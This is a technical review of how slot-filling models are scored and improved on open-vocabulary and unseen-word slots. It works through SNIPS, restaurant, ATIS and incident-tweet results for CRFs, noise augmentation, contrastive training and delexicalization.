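Overall recall is exactly the average of recall on the parts, weighted by their numbers of true slots. F1 also depends on how many slots the model predicted. If C is the number of correct predictions, T the number of true slots and P the number of predicted slots, then

F1 = 2C / (T + P)

This is the harmonic mean of precision and recall in another form. Overall F1 is therefore a weighted average in which the weight of the hard part is

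w_hard = (T_hard + P_hard) / (T + P)

This weight equals the hard slots' share of true slots only if the model predicts slots in the same proportion. If the model in the example still finds 140 hard slots but breaks others into pieces, so that it predicts 260 hard slots instead of 200, its F1 on them is 2 × 140 / (200 + 260) = 60.9%. Weighting the hard slots at 20% would give an overall F1 of 88.2%, but the actual figure is 2 × 900 / (1,000 + 1,060) = 87.4%, because their weight has risen to 22.3%.

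The approximation works well on published results. Ray and colleagues tested a recurrent model on a small dataset of Facebook requests, where message text made up 60.4% of the slots. The model scored 85.16% on messages and 96.8% on the other slots. The weighted average is 89.77%, close to the reported overall score of 89.82%.

In the same comparison, overall F1 rose by 3.1 points with Ray and colleagues' fix, even though F1 on the easier slots fell. It rose by 6.1 points on messages and fell by 1.4 points on the other slots. The fall may be due to chance, since these figures come from a single split with only about 240 test requests. If the fall is real, the fix widened the gap between F1 and a perfect score on the easier slots by more than 40%.

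Yan and colleagues do not give the share of hard slots in SNIPS, but it is possible to estimate their weight from the three F1 scores:

w_hard = (F1_easy − F1_all) / (F1_easy − F1_hard)

This gives 24.3% for their unmodified recurrent model and 23.2% for two improved versions. The test set was the same each time, so the difference must come from the predictions. It would fit with the unmodified model's tendency to split titles into several wrong slots.

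Errors on hard slots can also lower the score on easy ones. In "the sound of one hand clipping", for example, the false rating label counted as an error on the rating slot, which Yan and colleagues class as normal. Their method targeted open-vocabulary slots, but it also raised F1 on normal slots from 94.5% to 97.1%. They attribute this gain to less confusion from the surrounding words, and part of it may come from fewer false labels like this one.

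When researchers pick the subset by slot value, the subset scores may not combine to give the overall score. Augenstein and colleagues note that this is true of their scores for seen and unseen names, because they calculated those scores only on text that contained true names.

### Small subsets

A subset score is less certain than an overall score because it comes from fewer items. If a model finds a share p of n slots, the standard error is about √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that finds 70% of 200 hard slots and 90% of all 1,000 slots therefore has a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 76% on the hard slots and about 88% to 92% overall.

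F1 has no equally simple formula for its confidence interval, so a common solution is the bootstrap. A program draws utterances at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many as the original. It calculates subset F1 on this sample, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. It should draw whole utterances rather than single slots, because errors in the same utterance are often related. To compare two models, it should score both on each sample and record the difference.

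*Novel Slot Detection* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) reports 1,790 slot values in the SNIPS test set. If about 23% of them are open-vocabulary, a score of 86% on those roughly 410 values has a margin of error of more than three points either way. Guo and colleagues' lead of 0.79 points corresponds to about three slots.

Results also vary between training runs, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are partly random. Tu and Lignos trained each model five times. The standard deviation of BERT's recall on a corrected version of the CoNLL news data was 0.3 points for all unseen names, but 2.0 points for the 85 names with an unseen type. On one subset of OntoNotes, BERT was 19.5 points ahead of every other model, but this was a difference of only eight names out of 41.

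A study of a small subset needs both repeated training and the bootstrap, because they measure different kinds of uncertainty. Training a model ten times, as Wu and colleagues did, shows how much the score varies between training runs. The bootstrap estimates how much a trained model's score would vary on another 700 requests.

Some studies do not report the size of the subset at all. Wang and Jin give F1 on utterances with unseen words but not the number of such utterances. Readers can still set an upper limit, because the rest of the test set cannot score above 100%:

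w_hard ≤ (100 − F1_all) / (100 − F1_hard)

Their best unmodified model scored 93.52% on all of SNIPS and 70.17% on the requests with unseen words, so those requests can account for at most about 22% of the total weight. The same calculation gives at most 55% for their tweets. But they report that 26.5% of tokens are OOV and that tweets average 33 tokens, so almost every tweet should contain an unseen word. Either the unseen words were concentrated in about half the tweets, or Wang and Jin picked the subset in some other way.

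### Why the OOV rates for SNIPS disagree

Published out-of-vocabulary (OOV) rates for SNIPS differ by more than a factor of two, so they give readers only a rough idea of a subset's size.

| Paper | OOV rate | Training utterances | Vocabulary size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Jin | 2.7% | 13,784 | not given |
| Ray and colleagues | 2.9% | 13,784 | 11,604 |
| He and colleagues, Yan and colleagues, Wu and colleagues | 5.95% | 13,084 | 11,241 |

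These five rates probably come from two measurements, since Hongxia Jin co-wrote both papers with the lower rates, and Keqing He and Yuanmeng Yan co-wrote all three papers that give 5.95%.

One difference, the amount of training data, is unlikely to explain a rate twice as high. The papers with the higher rate set aside 700 utterances for tuning, so their vocabulary lacks any word that occurs only in those utterances. The larger vocabulary has only 363 more words, about 3%. When Wu and colleagues removed 28.7% of the training requests for another experiment, the OOV rate rose from 5.95% to 8.51%, so removing about 5% should have a much smaller effect.

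The counting method could explain more of the difference. Common words like "play" and "the" make up much of any test set, so counting every occurrence gives a lower OOV rate than counting each distinct word once. Wu and colleagues give the clearest definition, "the portion of OOV words in the test set", but even this fits both methods. The papers may also have treated capital letters, numbers or punctuation differently.

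SNIPS requests average about nine tokens, so if 2.7% of all token occurrences are OOV, at most 24% of requests contain an unseen word. If 5.95% are OOV, up to 54% of requests could contain one.

### Items that are hard for more than one reason

A slot can belong to both an OOV subset and an OOD subset. "Oppenheimer" in the example is both an unseen word and a film title, one of the types that Wang and Jin treat as OOD on SNIPS. They acknowledge this overlap when describing how they generate extra training data, where an address can count as either. Before the fix, their models' scores on the two SNIPS subsets differ by only about two points, as one would expect if the subsets shared many requests.

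A better comparison would divide the slots into four groups, according to whether the value contains an unseen word and whether the slot is open-vocabulary. If titles made of familiar words were almost as hard as titles with unseen words, the difficulty would come mainly from titles rather than from unseen words. However, each group would be smaller, so its score would be less certain.

Seen and unseen items can also differ in other ways. In the corrected CoNLL data, Tu and Lignos found that 85% of people's names but only 18% of place names were unseen. Comparing seen and unseen names therefore partly compares places with people, unless researchers compare each type separately.

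Names seen in training can be difficult too. On a set of online forum posts, Augenstein and colleagues' taggers averaged an F1 of about 1% on seen names, slightly below their score on unseen ones, because most of the seen names had a different label in the training data. The more recent *Padārtha* contains 1,227 test names whose correct label is not their usual one, and the fine-tuned models gave them the wrong label at least as often as the right one.

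## Open-vocabulary slots: how large the gap is and which training changes narrow it

A researcher needs only a list of the open-vocabulary slot types to pick hard test items by slot type. Several papers have used such lists to measure how badly models handle titles, names and messages. Most of these papers also propose a change to training or to the input that raises the score.

### The size of the gap

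Yan and colleagues tested a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the request in both directions, on SNIPS. It scored 71.78% on open-vocabulary slots, 94.50% on the rest, and 88.99% overall. By the weight formula in the previous section, open-vocabulary slots therefore made up about 24% of the total but accounted for 62% of the shortfall from 100%.

BERT scored 79.77% on open-vocabulary slots and 93.31% overall. Given the same share of open-vocabulary slots, it must have scored about 97.6% on ordinary slots. Switching from the recurrent model to BERT reduced the shortfall from 100% by more than half on ordinary slots but by only 28% on open-vocabulary slots.

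Yan and colleagues also tested both models on MIT-restaurant, a dataset of restaurant requests. In the table below, "about" marks scores calculated from the overall F1 and the share of open-vocabulary slots (24% in SNIPS and 70% in the restaurant data).

| Dataset and model | Open-vocabulary F1 (%) | Other slots F1 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS, recurrent | 71.8 | 94.5 | 22.7 |
| SNIPS, BERT | 79.8 | about 97.6 | about 18 |
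| Restaurants, recurrent | 70.4 | about 76 | about 6 |
| Restaurants, BERT | 75.4 | about 78 | about 2 |

The gap is small on restaurant requests because the other slots are hard too. The recurrent model did about equally badly on open-vocabulary slots in SNIPS and the restaurant dataset, but its score on the other slots was about 18 points lower for restaurants, where those slots are rating, hours, cuisine and price. People can describe a price or an opening time in many ways, and the restaurant dataset has about half as many training requests as SNIPS.

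In an earlier comparison, *Modeling with Recurrent Neural Networks for Open Vocabulary Slots* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) scored a recurrent model on ATIS and on three sets of requests to Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant. It also counted how many open-vocabulary values contained unknown words.

| Dataset | Open-vocabulary values with unknown words | Open-vocabulary F1 (%) | Other slots F1 (%) | Gap (points) |
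|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | 2.4% | 96.6 | 95.1 | −1.5 |
| Photo gallery | 4.8% | 96.4 | 98.9 | 2.4 |
| Calendar | 13.8% | 90.9 | 94.8 | 3.9 |
| Messages | 45.4% | 89.9 | 95.6 | 5.8 |

The gap grows with the share of unknown words, which suggests that unfamiliar vocabulary is part of the problem. Vocabulary can't be the only cause, because the gap on SNIPS is about four times as large as the gap on messages. The difference may arise because SNIPS has several open-vocabulary slot types with similar contents. A model that has found a title must still label it as a track, an album, a film or an "object name", whereas fewer slot types resemble the body of a text message.

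The size of the gap also depends on which slots are classed as open-vocabulary. Kim and colleagues counted city and airline names in ATIS as open-vocabulary, while Yan and colleagues left ATIS out for lack of such slots. Yan and colleagues also classed similar slots differently across datasets, with "dish" as open-vocabulary in restaurant requests but "served dish" as normal in SNIPS. Seven of the ten SNIPS slot types with the highest error rates were on their open-vocabulary list, and the other three were genre, cuisine and served dish. Moving those three to the list would raise the score on the remaining normal slots.

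### Scoring the tags together

A plain tagger chooses the most probable tag for each word separately, so it can split a title in the middle. These errors account for part of the gap and have little to do with unfamiliar text. Wu and colleagues point out that articles and prepositions are especially confusing because they usually have the tag O but also occur inside long values such as film titles.

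Suppose a model has correctly tagged "the sound" in "search for the sound of silence" as the start of an object name. For "of", it gives O a probability of 0.6 and I-object name 0.4. For "silence", it gives I-object name 0.9, and O and B-object name 0.05 each. A plain tagger will output O and then I, which is an invalid sequence because an I tag has to continue a value that has already started.

A conditional random field (CRF) is an output layer that scores the whole tag sequence:

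score(y) = Σ [U(yₜ) + A(yₜ₋₁, yₜ)]

Here U is the network's score for a tag at word t, and A is a learned score for each pair of neighboring tags. The pair O, I never occurs in the training data, so it gets a very low score. If the other pairs score about the same, the CRF tags "of silence" as I, I, with a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which keeps the title whole. The alternatives that start with O reach only 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03.

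In Yan and colleagues' experiments, adding a CRF raised the recurrent model's score on open-vocabulary slots from 71.78% to 79.71%, almost the same as BERT's score without a CRF. The CRF adds no information about titles and no new examples, so 28% of the recurrent model's original shortfall from 100% must have come from tags that did not fit together. Adding a CRF is therefore a baseline that any more complex method should beat.

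### Adding noise to slot words

Another group of remedies changes the slot values during training, so that the model has to rely more on the carrier phrase. *Simple is Better! Lightweight Data Augmentation for Low Resource Slot Filling* (2020) replaces a slot value with another of the same type from the training data. "Play a song by Bob Dylan" might become "play a song by Nina Simone". This produces new combinations of values and phrasings but no new values.

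Kim, Roh and Kim (2019), in *Data Augmentation by Data Noising for Open-vocabulary Slots in Spoken Language Understanding*, used random numbers instead of real values. Their motivating example is "i d like a table for midday at the unseen bean". Few people would recognize "the unseen bean" as a restaurant on its own, but the words before it make this clear. During training, the method looks up the vector eₜ of each word, draws a random vector v, and adds it only to the slot words:

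eₜ′ = eₜ + bₜv

where bₜ is 1 for a word inside a slot and 0 for a word in the carrier phrase. The model receives a different v each time, as if a new and unknown name had appeared in the same request.

Slot F1 rose from 89.7% to 92.6% on SNIPS and from 72.6% to 74.6% on restaurant requests, but fell from 95.9% to 95.8% on ATIS. This makes sense, since the longest slot value has 20 words in SNIPS, 10 in the restaurant data and 5 in ATIS. Giving the network the neighboring words as additional input raised F1 to 92.9% on SNIPS, 75.2% on restaurant requests and 96.2% on ATIS.

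Kim, Roh and Kim reported only overall scores for random noise. When Yan and colleagues reran the method, it raised F1 on open-vocabulary slots in SNIPS by 10.6 points, to 82.35%, but lowered F1 on restaurant names by 7.62 points. Yan and colleagues do not report how many restaurant names the test set contains, so the drop could come from a few errors.

### Noise in the most harmful direction

Yan and colleagues replaced the random vector with one calculated to cause the model as much difficulty as possible. Each training step works as follows:

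1. The model tags the request as usual, and the program calculates the loss L.
2. The program calculates the gradient g, which shows how L would change with a small change to each word vector.
3. It scales the gradient to a fixed length ε, which gives the noise v = εg/‖g‖, and sets the noise to zero for every word outside an open-vocabulary slot.
4. The model tags the request again with the noise added, which gives a second loss L′.
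5. The program updates the model to reduce αL + (1 − α)L′, with α = 0.5.

The formula in the third step follows from a standard approximation. For a small change v, the loss rises by about g · v, and among all vectors of length ε this product is largest when v points in the same direction as g. If g = (0.3, 0.4), its length is 0.5. With ε = 1.5, the noise is (0.9, 1.2) and the loss rises by about 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.75. Random noise of the same length is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so on average it barely changes the loss.

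The method raised the recurrent model's F1 on open-vocabulary slots in SNIPS from 71.78% to 86.09%, reducing the error by 51%. The next table compares it with the simpler remedies, also by F1 (%) on open-vocabulary slots. Yan and colleagues tuned their models on the validation requests and used the test requests for the main results.

| Model | SNIPS validation | SNIPS test | Restaurants test |
|---|---|---|---|
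| Recurrent | 78.91 | 71.78 | 70.39 |
| Recurrent + CRF | 83.55 | 79.71 | 75.45 |
| Recurrent + random noise | 81.92 | 82.35 | 75.51 |
| Recurrent + calculated noise | 85.57 | 86.09 | 77.48 |
| BERT | 84.09 | 79.77 | 75.40 |
| BERT + CRF | 88.05 | 84.99 | 79.55 |
| BERT + random noise | 88.05 | 87.32 | 79.68 |
| BERT + calculated noise | 88.24 | 88.06 | 81.78 |

Calculated noise comes first in every column, but its lead varies widely. On the SNIPS test set, the recurrent model did 6.4 points better with calculated noise than with a CRF. On the validation set the difference was 2.0 points, and for BERT it was 0.2. For the recurrent model, random noise did worse than a CRF on the validation set but better on the test set. Each set has 700 requests, evidently too few to rank the remedies reliably.

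The restaurant results, from 1,521 test requests, are steadier. A CRF and random noise did equally well, and calculated noise beat both by about two points with either kind of model. Two points is probably a fairer estimate of what the calculated direction adds than the larger SNIPS figures.

Yan and colleagues' unmodified recurrent model scored 7.1 points lower on the test set than on the validation set, and BERT scored 4.3 points lower. They interpret these drops as overfitting to familiar values. Models trained with noise lost less than a point or gained slightly. The validation requests come from the original training pool, so they may well share more titles with the training data than the test requests do. If so, the comparison supports the idea that noise makes a model rely less on memorized titles. The models with a CRF still lost three or four points, as one would expect if a CRF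 mainly makes the tags consistent.

The method needs a list of open-vocabulary slots, but only during training. Adding the calculated noise to every slot, rather than only the listed ones, lowered the score from 86.09% to 84.44%, still above the result for random noise. The length of the noise mattered more, with scores of 84.44% at ε = 1.0 and 82.05% at ε = 3.0. Yan and colleagues made these comparisons on the test set, so the main result is somewhat optimistic if they also used the comparisons to choose ε = 1.5.

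### Training on altered copies

Adding noise to a word's vector may move it to a point that doesn't correspond to any real word. *Augmenting Slot Values and Contexts for Spoken Language Understanding with Pretrained Models* (2021) instead used BART, a language model trained to restore damaged text, to generate new slot values from the rest of the request and a description of the slot. Most earlier work on generating requests had varied the wording around the values rather than the values themselves.

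Guo and colleagues combined new slot values with artificial misspellings. They first trained BART to fill gaps in tweets, then masked the slot words in the training requests and had BART replace them. They also made three misspelled copies of each request, one with typos from neighboring keys, one with the kinds of mistakes software makes when reading printed text, and one with letters inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced at random.

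Ordinary training on these copies would treat them as separate examples. Guo and colleagues added contrastive training, which teaches the network to represent a request and its altered copy by similar vectors. If h is the vector of the original request and h⁺ that of its copy, the loss for the copies with new values is

−log [exp(sim(h, h⁺)/c) / Σⱼ exp(sim(h, hⱼ)/c)]

where sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, the sum covers the requests in the same training batch, and c is a constant. The loss falls when the copy moves closer to the original and when other requests move further away. A related loss handles the misspelled copies, and the usual slot-filling loss applies as well.

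With a recurrent network, the full system scored 86.88% on open-vocabulary slots in SNIPS, 0.79 points more than the calculated-noise method. With BERT, the lead was 0.31 points. Guo and colleagues' recurrent network had a CRF and started from GloVe word vectors pretrained on a large body of text, while Yan and colleagues' model had no CRF. These differences, rather than contrastive training, may explain the small lead.

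The recurrent model with a CRF is a fairer baseline, although it still seems to have lacked the GloVe vectors. Guo and colleagues removed each kind of altered copy in turn and also tested every version on misspelled requests. All figures are F1 in %.

| Recurrent model with CRF | All slots | Open-vocabulary slots | All slots, misspelled requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altered copies | 92.28 | 79.71 | 50.44 |
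| Misspelled copies only | 92.74 | 80.88 | 63.68 |
| Copies with new values only | 92.94 | 83.19 | 54.73 |
| Both | 95.35 | 86.88 | 65.31 |

As intended, new values mainly helped with open-vocabulary slots and misspelled copies mainly helped with misspellings. It is less clear why the two together raised the score on open-vocabulary slots by 7.2 points when they raised it by only 1.2 and 3.5 separately. Guo and colleagues do not report how much their results vary between training runs, so part of the difference could be chance.

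The misspelling test also shows that gains on open-vocabulary slots carry over only weakly to misspelled requests. Calculated noise had raised the recurrent model's score on open-vocabulary slots by 14.3 points, but it raised the score on misspelled requests by only 3.6, from 48.91% to 52.49%. BERT scored eight points higher than the recurrent model on open-vocabulary slots but less than one point higher on misspelled requests. In Guo and colleagues' example, "curacao" loses its country label when one wrong letter turns it into "cukacao".

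With Guo and colleagues' training, BERT scored 66.37% on misspelled SNIPS requests, up from 49.62%. It still scored about 30 points lower than on correctly spelled requests. The gain may be smaller for real typing errors, because the artificial errors in both the training and test data are changes to individual characters.

### Information about unseen words

Unseen words need a different approach when the carrier phrase does not determine the label. For each word in a request, the WordNet-based system of He and colleagues retrieves the concepts the word can express, then the more specific concepts under each one. An attention layer compares these concepts with BERT's vector for the word in context and gives the most relevant ones the most weight. It can also put weight on an extra vector that stands for "no useful concept". The final layers combine the result with BERT's vector and predict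 the tags.

Most of the improvement came from WordNet, not from the CRF in these final layers. With a tenth of the SNIPS training data, BERT scored 90.01%, the system without WordNet 90.22%, and the full system 91.24%, so WordNet accounted for about one point of the 1.2-point gain. Removing only the more specific concepts lowered the score by 0.4 points.

He et al. did not score open-vocabulary slots separately, and WordNet probably helps little with many of them. It can connect "scat singing" with other kinds of music, but it is unlikely to help with a song called "look to you", because the words in the title are all familiar and none of their meanings relate to music.

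Spelling also provides information about unseen words. *Domain Adaptation of Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2016) added vectors built from each word's letters to the usual word vectors and compared the results by slot type. The biggest improvements were for departure and arrival places in bus requests and for amenities in accommodation requests, all of which have varied values. Slots for prices, departure dates and types of discount did worse. A place name may have a familiar ending, but the characters in a number give little indication of whether it is a price.

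Kim and colleagues went further in 2018 and built every word vector from letters. They also added a second recurrent layer to carry information about the whole sentence, accounted for the distance between words, and trained the network to predict missing words. On open-vocabulary slots in Bixby messages, their best version scored 94.4%, compared with 89.9% for the earlier recurrent model. It correctly marked all of "i just finished the last of my exams" as the message, while the earlier model marked only "just finished" and labeled "exams" as a search keyword.

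The same model also extended a slot too far in an ATIS request for transport in "boston late night", labeling all three words as a city. Its score on the other slots in ATIS fell slightly, from 95.1% to 94.4%. Kim and colleagues do not test the parts of their model separately on open-vocabulary slots, so it is unclear how much the letter-based vectors contributed.

### Replacing values with placeholders

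Unlike the earlier remedies, delexicalization changes the request rather than the model. It replaces a slot value with a placeholder for its type. A request containing a name and a long message becomes "tell CONTACT MESSAGE", so the model no longer has to interpret the words of the message. But the system has to find the value before it can replace it.

A program can find names that occur in the training data by searching the request for matching words, but this does not work for a message that nobody has sent before. Ray and colleagues therefore developed iterative delexicalization, which uses the model's uncertainty to estimate where the rest of a value might be. To teach a recurrent model how placeholders fit into a request, they first trained it on ordinary requests together with copies in which each slot value had, for example, a 0.75 probability of being replaced by a placeholder.

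The model gives every possible tag of a word a probability p. The uncertainty at that word is the entropy

E = −Σ p log p

which is zero when the model is certain of one tag and rises as the probabilities become more even. The confidence score for a whole request is the number of words divided by the sum of their entropies.

In the request "tell Alice happy birthday old friend", "Alice" is a contact name from the training data, so the system tries one version with the name and one with a placeholder. This example uses invented entropies and a threshold of 0.05, and assumes that the version with the placeholder scores higher.

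| Pass | Request | Entropy of each word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | tell CONTACT happy birthday old friend | 0.01, 0.02, 0.30, 0.37, 0.60, 0.50 | 6/1.80 = 3.3 |
| 1 | tell CONTACT MESSAGE old friend | 0.01, 0.02, 0.07, 0.50, 0.40 | 5/1.00 = 5.0 |
| 2 | tell CONTACT MESSAGE | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 3/0.06 = 50.0 |

The model initially tags only "happy birthday" as message text, and the first pass replaces those two words with a placeholder. The second pass extends the placeholder to neighboring words on either side whose entropy is above the threshold. This adds "old" and "friend" but not CONTACT, whose entropy is only 0.02. No further replacement is possible, so the system labels all four original words as the message.

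Another rule also substitutes a placeholder for a run of I tags with no B tag at the beginning. A CRF would make such sequences unlikely, so the two methods partly address the same errors.

The confidence score can rise even when the placeholder replaces words that were not part of the message, because replacing several uncertain words with one placeholder removes their entropies from the sum. In "tell Alice happy birthday tomorrow", "tomorrow" might be the time to send the message. Ray and colleagues argue that a wrong replacement typically lowers the model's confidence, but they do not report how often this check fails.

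The results show where the repeated passes are useful (slot F1 in %).

| Recurrent model | SNIPS | Facebook requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 90.64 | 84.46 |
| With a CRF | 91.91 | 86.79 |
| Placeholders by word matching only | 92.56 | 85.65 |
| Iterative delexicalization | 93.24 | 89.22 |

On SNIPS, simple matching produced about three quarters of the gain, presumably because many names in the test set also occur in the training data. On the Facebook requests, where most slots contain message text, it produced only a quarter. The Facebook figures are averages over five splits of 1,191 requests, which makes them more reliable than figures from a single split of such a small dataset.

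A second recurrent model gave a less favorable result. Its score on SNIPS rose from 85.25% to 88.14% with delexicalization, but its developers had originally reported 88.80% without it. Ray and colleagues used default settings rather than tuning the model, so better tuning would have improved its score at least as much as their method did.

Iterative delexicalization is practical for slots whose values change often, because a company can add new film or song titles to the matching list without retraining the model. However, Ray and colleagues applied the repeated passes only to slots they had named in advance, so the system needs the list of those slots whenever it processes a request.

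### How well the gains hold up

Most of these papers started from similar recurrent models, but their starting scores on SNIPS differ. The table gives overall slot F1 because only some papers report open-vocabulary slots separately.

| Remedy | Before (%) | After (%) | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRF, in Ray and colleagues | 90.64 | 91.91 | 14% |
| CRF, in Yan and colleagues | 88.99 | 92.28 | 30% |
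| WordNet (He and colleagues) | 89.30 | 90.81 | 14% |
| Iterative delexicalization (Ray and colleagues) | 90.64 | 93.24 | 28% |
| Random noise and neighboring words (Kim, Roh and Kim) | 89.68 | 92.93 | 31% |
| Calculated noise (Yan and colleagues) | 88.99 | 94.55 | 51% |
| Altered copies and a CRF (Guo and colleagues) | 88.99 | 95.35 | 58% |

The largest improvements were measured against the lowest baseline. Adding the same CRF layer improved results more than twice as much in Yan and colleagues' experiments as in Ray and colleagues', so a weak starting model probably made the other remedies look better too. The error reduction for Guo and colleagues' method falls from 58% to 40% when it is measured against the model with a CRF.

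On SNIPS, calculated noise raised BERT's score on open-vocabulary slots by 8.3 points, compared with 14.3 for the recurrent model. With BERT, calculated noise beat random noise by only 0.74 points, or about three slots. On restaurant requests, however, BERT gained nearly as much as the recurrent model (6.4 points compared with 7.1), perhaps because it still had more room to improve there.

Even the BERT results may overstate the benefit. Yan and colleagues reported an overall F1 of 93.31% on SNIPS for their unmodified BERT model, while He and colleagues, all three of whom also co-wrote the Yan paper, reported 95.17% for theirs in the same year. In Weld and colleagues' comparison, a BERT model trained jointly on intents and slots reached 96.9% with no special treatment of open-vocabulary slots. That is higher than the best overall score for BERT with any remedy in Yan and colleagues (95.87%)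 or Guo and colleagues (95.96%).

It is possible to estimate how well that joint model must have handled open-vocabulary slots. It was missing 3.1 points overall. If open-vocabulary slots have a weight of 24% and *all* the missing score came from them, the model's F1 on those slots would be

100 − 3.1/0.24 = 87.1%

This is close to a minimum, because some of the errors must have been on other slots. If the errors were distributed as in Yan and colleagues' BERT model, the figure would be about 91%, higher than the 88.06% that BERT reached with calculated noise. The comparison is not exact, because the papers may have prepared the data differently, but it suggests that a well-trained joint BERT model had already closed much of the gap on SNIPS, and that it is still unknown how much the special remedies would help such a model.

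### Open-vocabulary slots in newer work

Newer work on slot filling often uses large language models, which write out the slot values instead of tagging each word. In *Do Large Language Model Understand Multi-Intent Spoken Language?*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three such models, each with about seven billion parameters, on a version of SNIPS that joins up to three requests. The best reached a slot F1 of 96.7%, compared with 96.4% for a much smaller model based on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. These scores cover all slots, so we can't tell from them which model was better on open-vocabulary slots. If those slots have roughly the same weight as in the original SNIPS, both models must have scored at least about 85% on them.

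When a model writes out values, its accuracy also depends on the output format. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, published in January 2026, eight fine-tuned language models averaged an F1 of 91.9% on two general datasets when they copied the sentence and put brackets around the names. The average fell to 53.9% when they had to give the position of each name by counting characters. The models' errors tended to be wrong types, which the paper attributes to a mismatch between the models' knowledge and the detailed rules of each dataset. Slot types such as "entity name" and "object name" in SNIPS depend on similar conventions, so a model could recognize a song title and still mislabel it.

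Hacioglu, Manjunath and Stolcke (2025), in *SpeechLLMs for Large-scale Contextualized Zero-shot Slot Filling*, tested unfamiliar slot types rather than unfamiliar values. They trained models on call-center conversations and tested them on calls in which only 48% of the slot labels overlapped with those from training. A model that can handle a new label such as "policy number" will not necessarily find the end of a long message. Their F1 also gives credit for partial matches, so it would count "road trip" as at least partly right when the playlist is "summer road trip". A model could therefore cut titles and messages short and still score well.

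## The same models on SNIPS and on incident tweets

In 2022, Wang and Jin tested slot filling on text that is longer and messier than SNIPS. They trained three recurrent joint models separately on SNIPS and on a new set of tweets about fires, crimes and accidents. They applied the same fix to each model on both datasets, so their results show how much worse the models do on tweets and whether the fix helps more there.

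### Tweets from police and fire departments

The tweets come from 82 official police and fire department accounts in 23 American cities and date from January and February 2019. Crowd workers picked out the ones that reported an incident and left out duplicates, which left 885 tweets. Wang and Jin used 620 for training and 265 for testing.

Each tweet belongs to one of four incident types, which serve as intents: fire (29.7%), traffic accident (28.4%), crime (27.6%) and natural disaster (14.3%). Annotators also labeled the words that give the incident, date, time and address. A fifth label, auxiliary text, covers the free-form description of what happened. It accounts for 23.6% of all words, nearly twice the share of addresses.

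| | SNIPS | Incident tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 13,784 | 620 |
| Test examples | 700 | 265 |
| Average length in tokens | 9.0 | 33.2 |
| Intents or incident types | 7 | 4 |
| Slot types | 39 | 5 |
| Share of text counted as OOD | 5.2% | 23.6% |
| OOV tokens | 2.7% | 26.5% |

Wang and Jin attribute the high OOV rate to the number of accounts, since the training and test tweets can come from different departments with different vocabularies. The small training set must also contribute, because 620 tweets contain far fewer distinct words than a larger sample would.

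The OOD figures are less informative, because Wang and Jin don't measure how much any text differs from the training data. The 23.6% is the share of words labeled as auxiliary text, and the 5.2% for SNIPS is the share of words in film and object names. A stock phrase like "please avoid the area" would count as OOD if annotators labeled it as auxiliary text, while an oddly worded address would not. The SNIPS figure also leaves out songs, albums and playlists, whose names are just as open-ended. Including them would make the two datasets look more alike.

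### Replace, expand and merge

The fix is a pipeline that changes both the training data and how the model tags new text. It builds on delexicalization and closely resembles the iterative version by Ray and colleagues.

The pipeline adds two kinds of altered copies of each tweet to the training data. In the first kind, a placeholder replaces a labeled part of the tweet, such as the address or the whole description. In the second, the "unknown" symbol replaces words that vary widely, such as times, dates, house numbers and city names. The pipeline makes this second replacement only with a certain probability, so that the model does not come to depend on the symbol. In Wang and Jin's example, one tweet produces six altered copies.

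Wang and Jin illustrate how the system tags a new tweet with a police appeal about "a residential burglary" in "the block of S. 84th st., Hazardville" on May 14. The system processes it in three steps:

1. **Replace.** "Burglary" and "Hazardville" do not occur in the training data, so the unknown symbol replaces them. The program then searches for phrases that it collected from the training data and replaces them with placeholders for the address, the date and the auxiliary text.
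2. **Expand.** The model tags the result and gives each word's tag a probability. A placeholder takes in a neighboring word if the probability of that word's tag is below 0.9 and also below the probability at the edge of the placeholder. The model then tags the new version, and the step repeats until no neighbor qualifies.
3. **Merge.** If an unknown symbol next to a placeholder has the same label as the placeholder, the system joins the two.

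The next table shows the address at each of these steps. The probabilities are invented, and the example assumes that only "84th st." matches an address from the training data.

| Text | Tag | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| of | O | 0.97 | stays outside |
| S. | address | 0.70 | added in the expand step |
| 84th st. (now a placeholder) | address | 0.95 | found by matching |
| Hazardville (now the unknown symbol) | address | 0.93 | added in the merge step |
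| on | O | 0.98 | stays outside |

The expand step adds the words whose tags are least certain because an uncertain word beside part of an address is probably more of the same unfamiliar address. The model usually tags ordinary words like "on" with confidence, so the step tends to leave them out. The merge step is necessary because the expand step also leaves out unknown words that the model has already labeled confidently.

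The expand rule compares probabilities without checking the neighbor's label. If the model tagged "of" as O with a probability of only 0.80, the rule would add "of" to the address, and exact-match scoring would count the whole address as wrong. Ray and colleagues' system guards against some bad replacements by comparing its confidence in different versions of the request, but Wang and Jin describe no such comparison.

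Wang and Jin present the example as a tweet from their test set, but its date falls outside their collection period. About 170 of the training tweets should concern crimes, so it would also be surprising if none contained the word "burglary".

### Larger gains or fewer errors

Two of the three models, the Attention BiRNN and the Slot-Gated BiRNN, are the ones Ray and colleagues used. Wang and Jin developed the third, the Bi-model, with a colleague in 2018. It pairs two recurrent networks. The table gives slot F1 (%) without and with the pipeline, for the whole test set and the two difficult subsets.

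| Dataset and model | All | OOD subset | OOV subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS, Attention BiRNN | 90.64 → 94.35 | 66.12 → 87.81 | 68.38 → 90.35 |
| SNIPS, Slot-Gated BiRNN | 85.26 → 89.31 | 63.53 → 83.26 | 65.35 → 86.83 |
| SNIPS, Bi-model | 93.52 → 96.36 | 68.28 → 88.35 | 70.17 → 91.48 |
| Tweets, Attention BiRNN | 63.04 → 76.48 | 31.13 → 62.96 | 35.28 → 65.73 |
| Tweets, Slot-Gated BiRNN | 58.86 → 69.42 | 26.52 → 57.42 | 30.39 → 60.04 |
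| Tweets, Bi-model | 67.12 → 78.16 | 36.83 → 68.95 | 40.23 → 71.06 |

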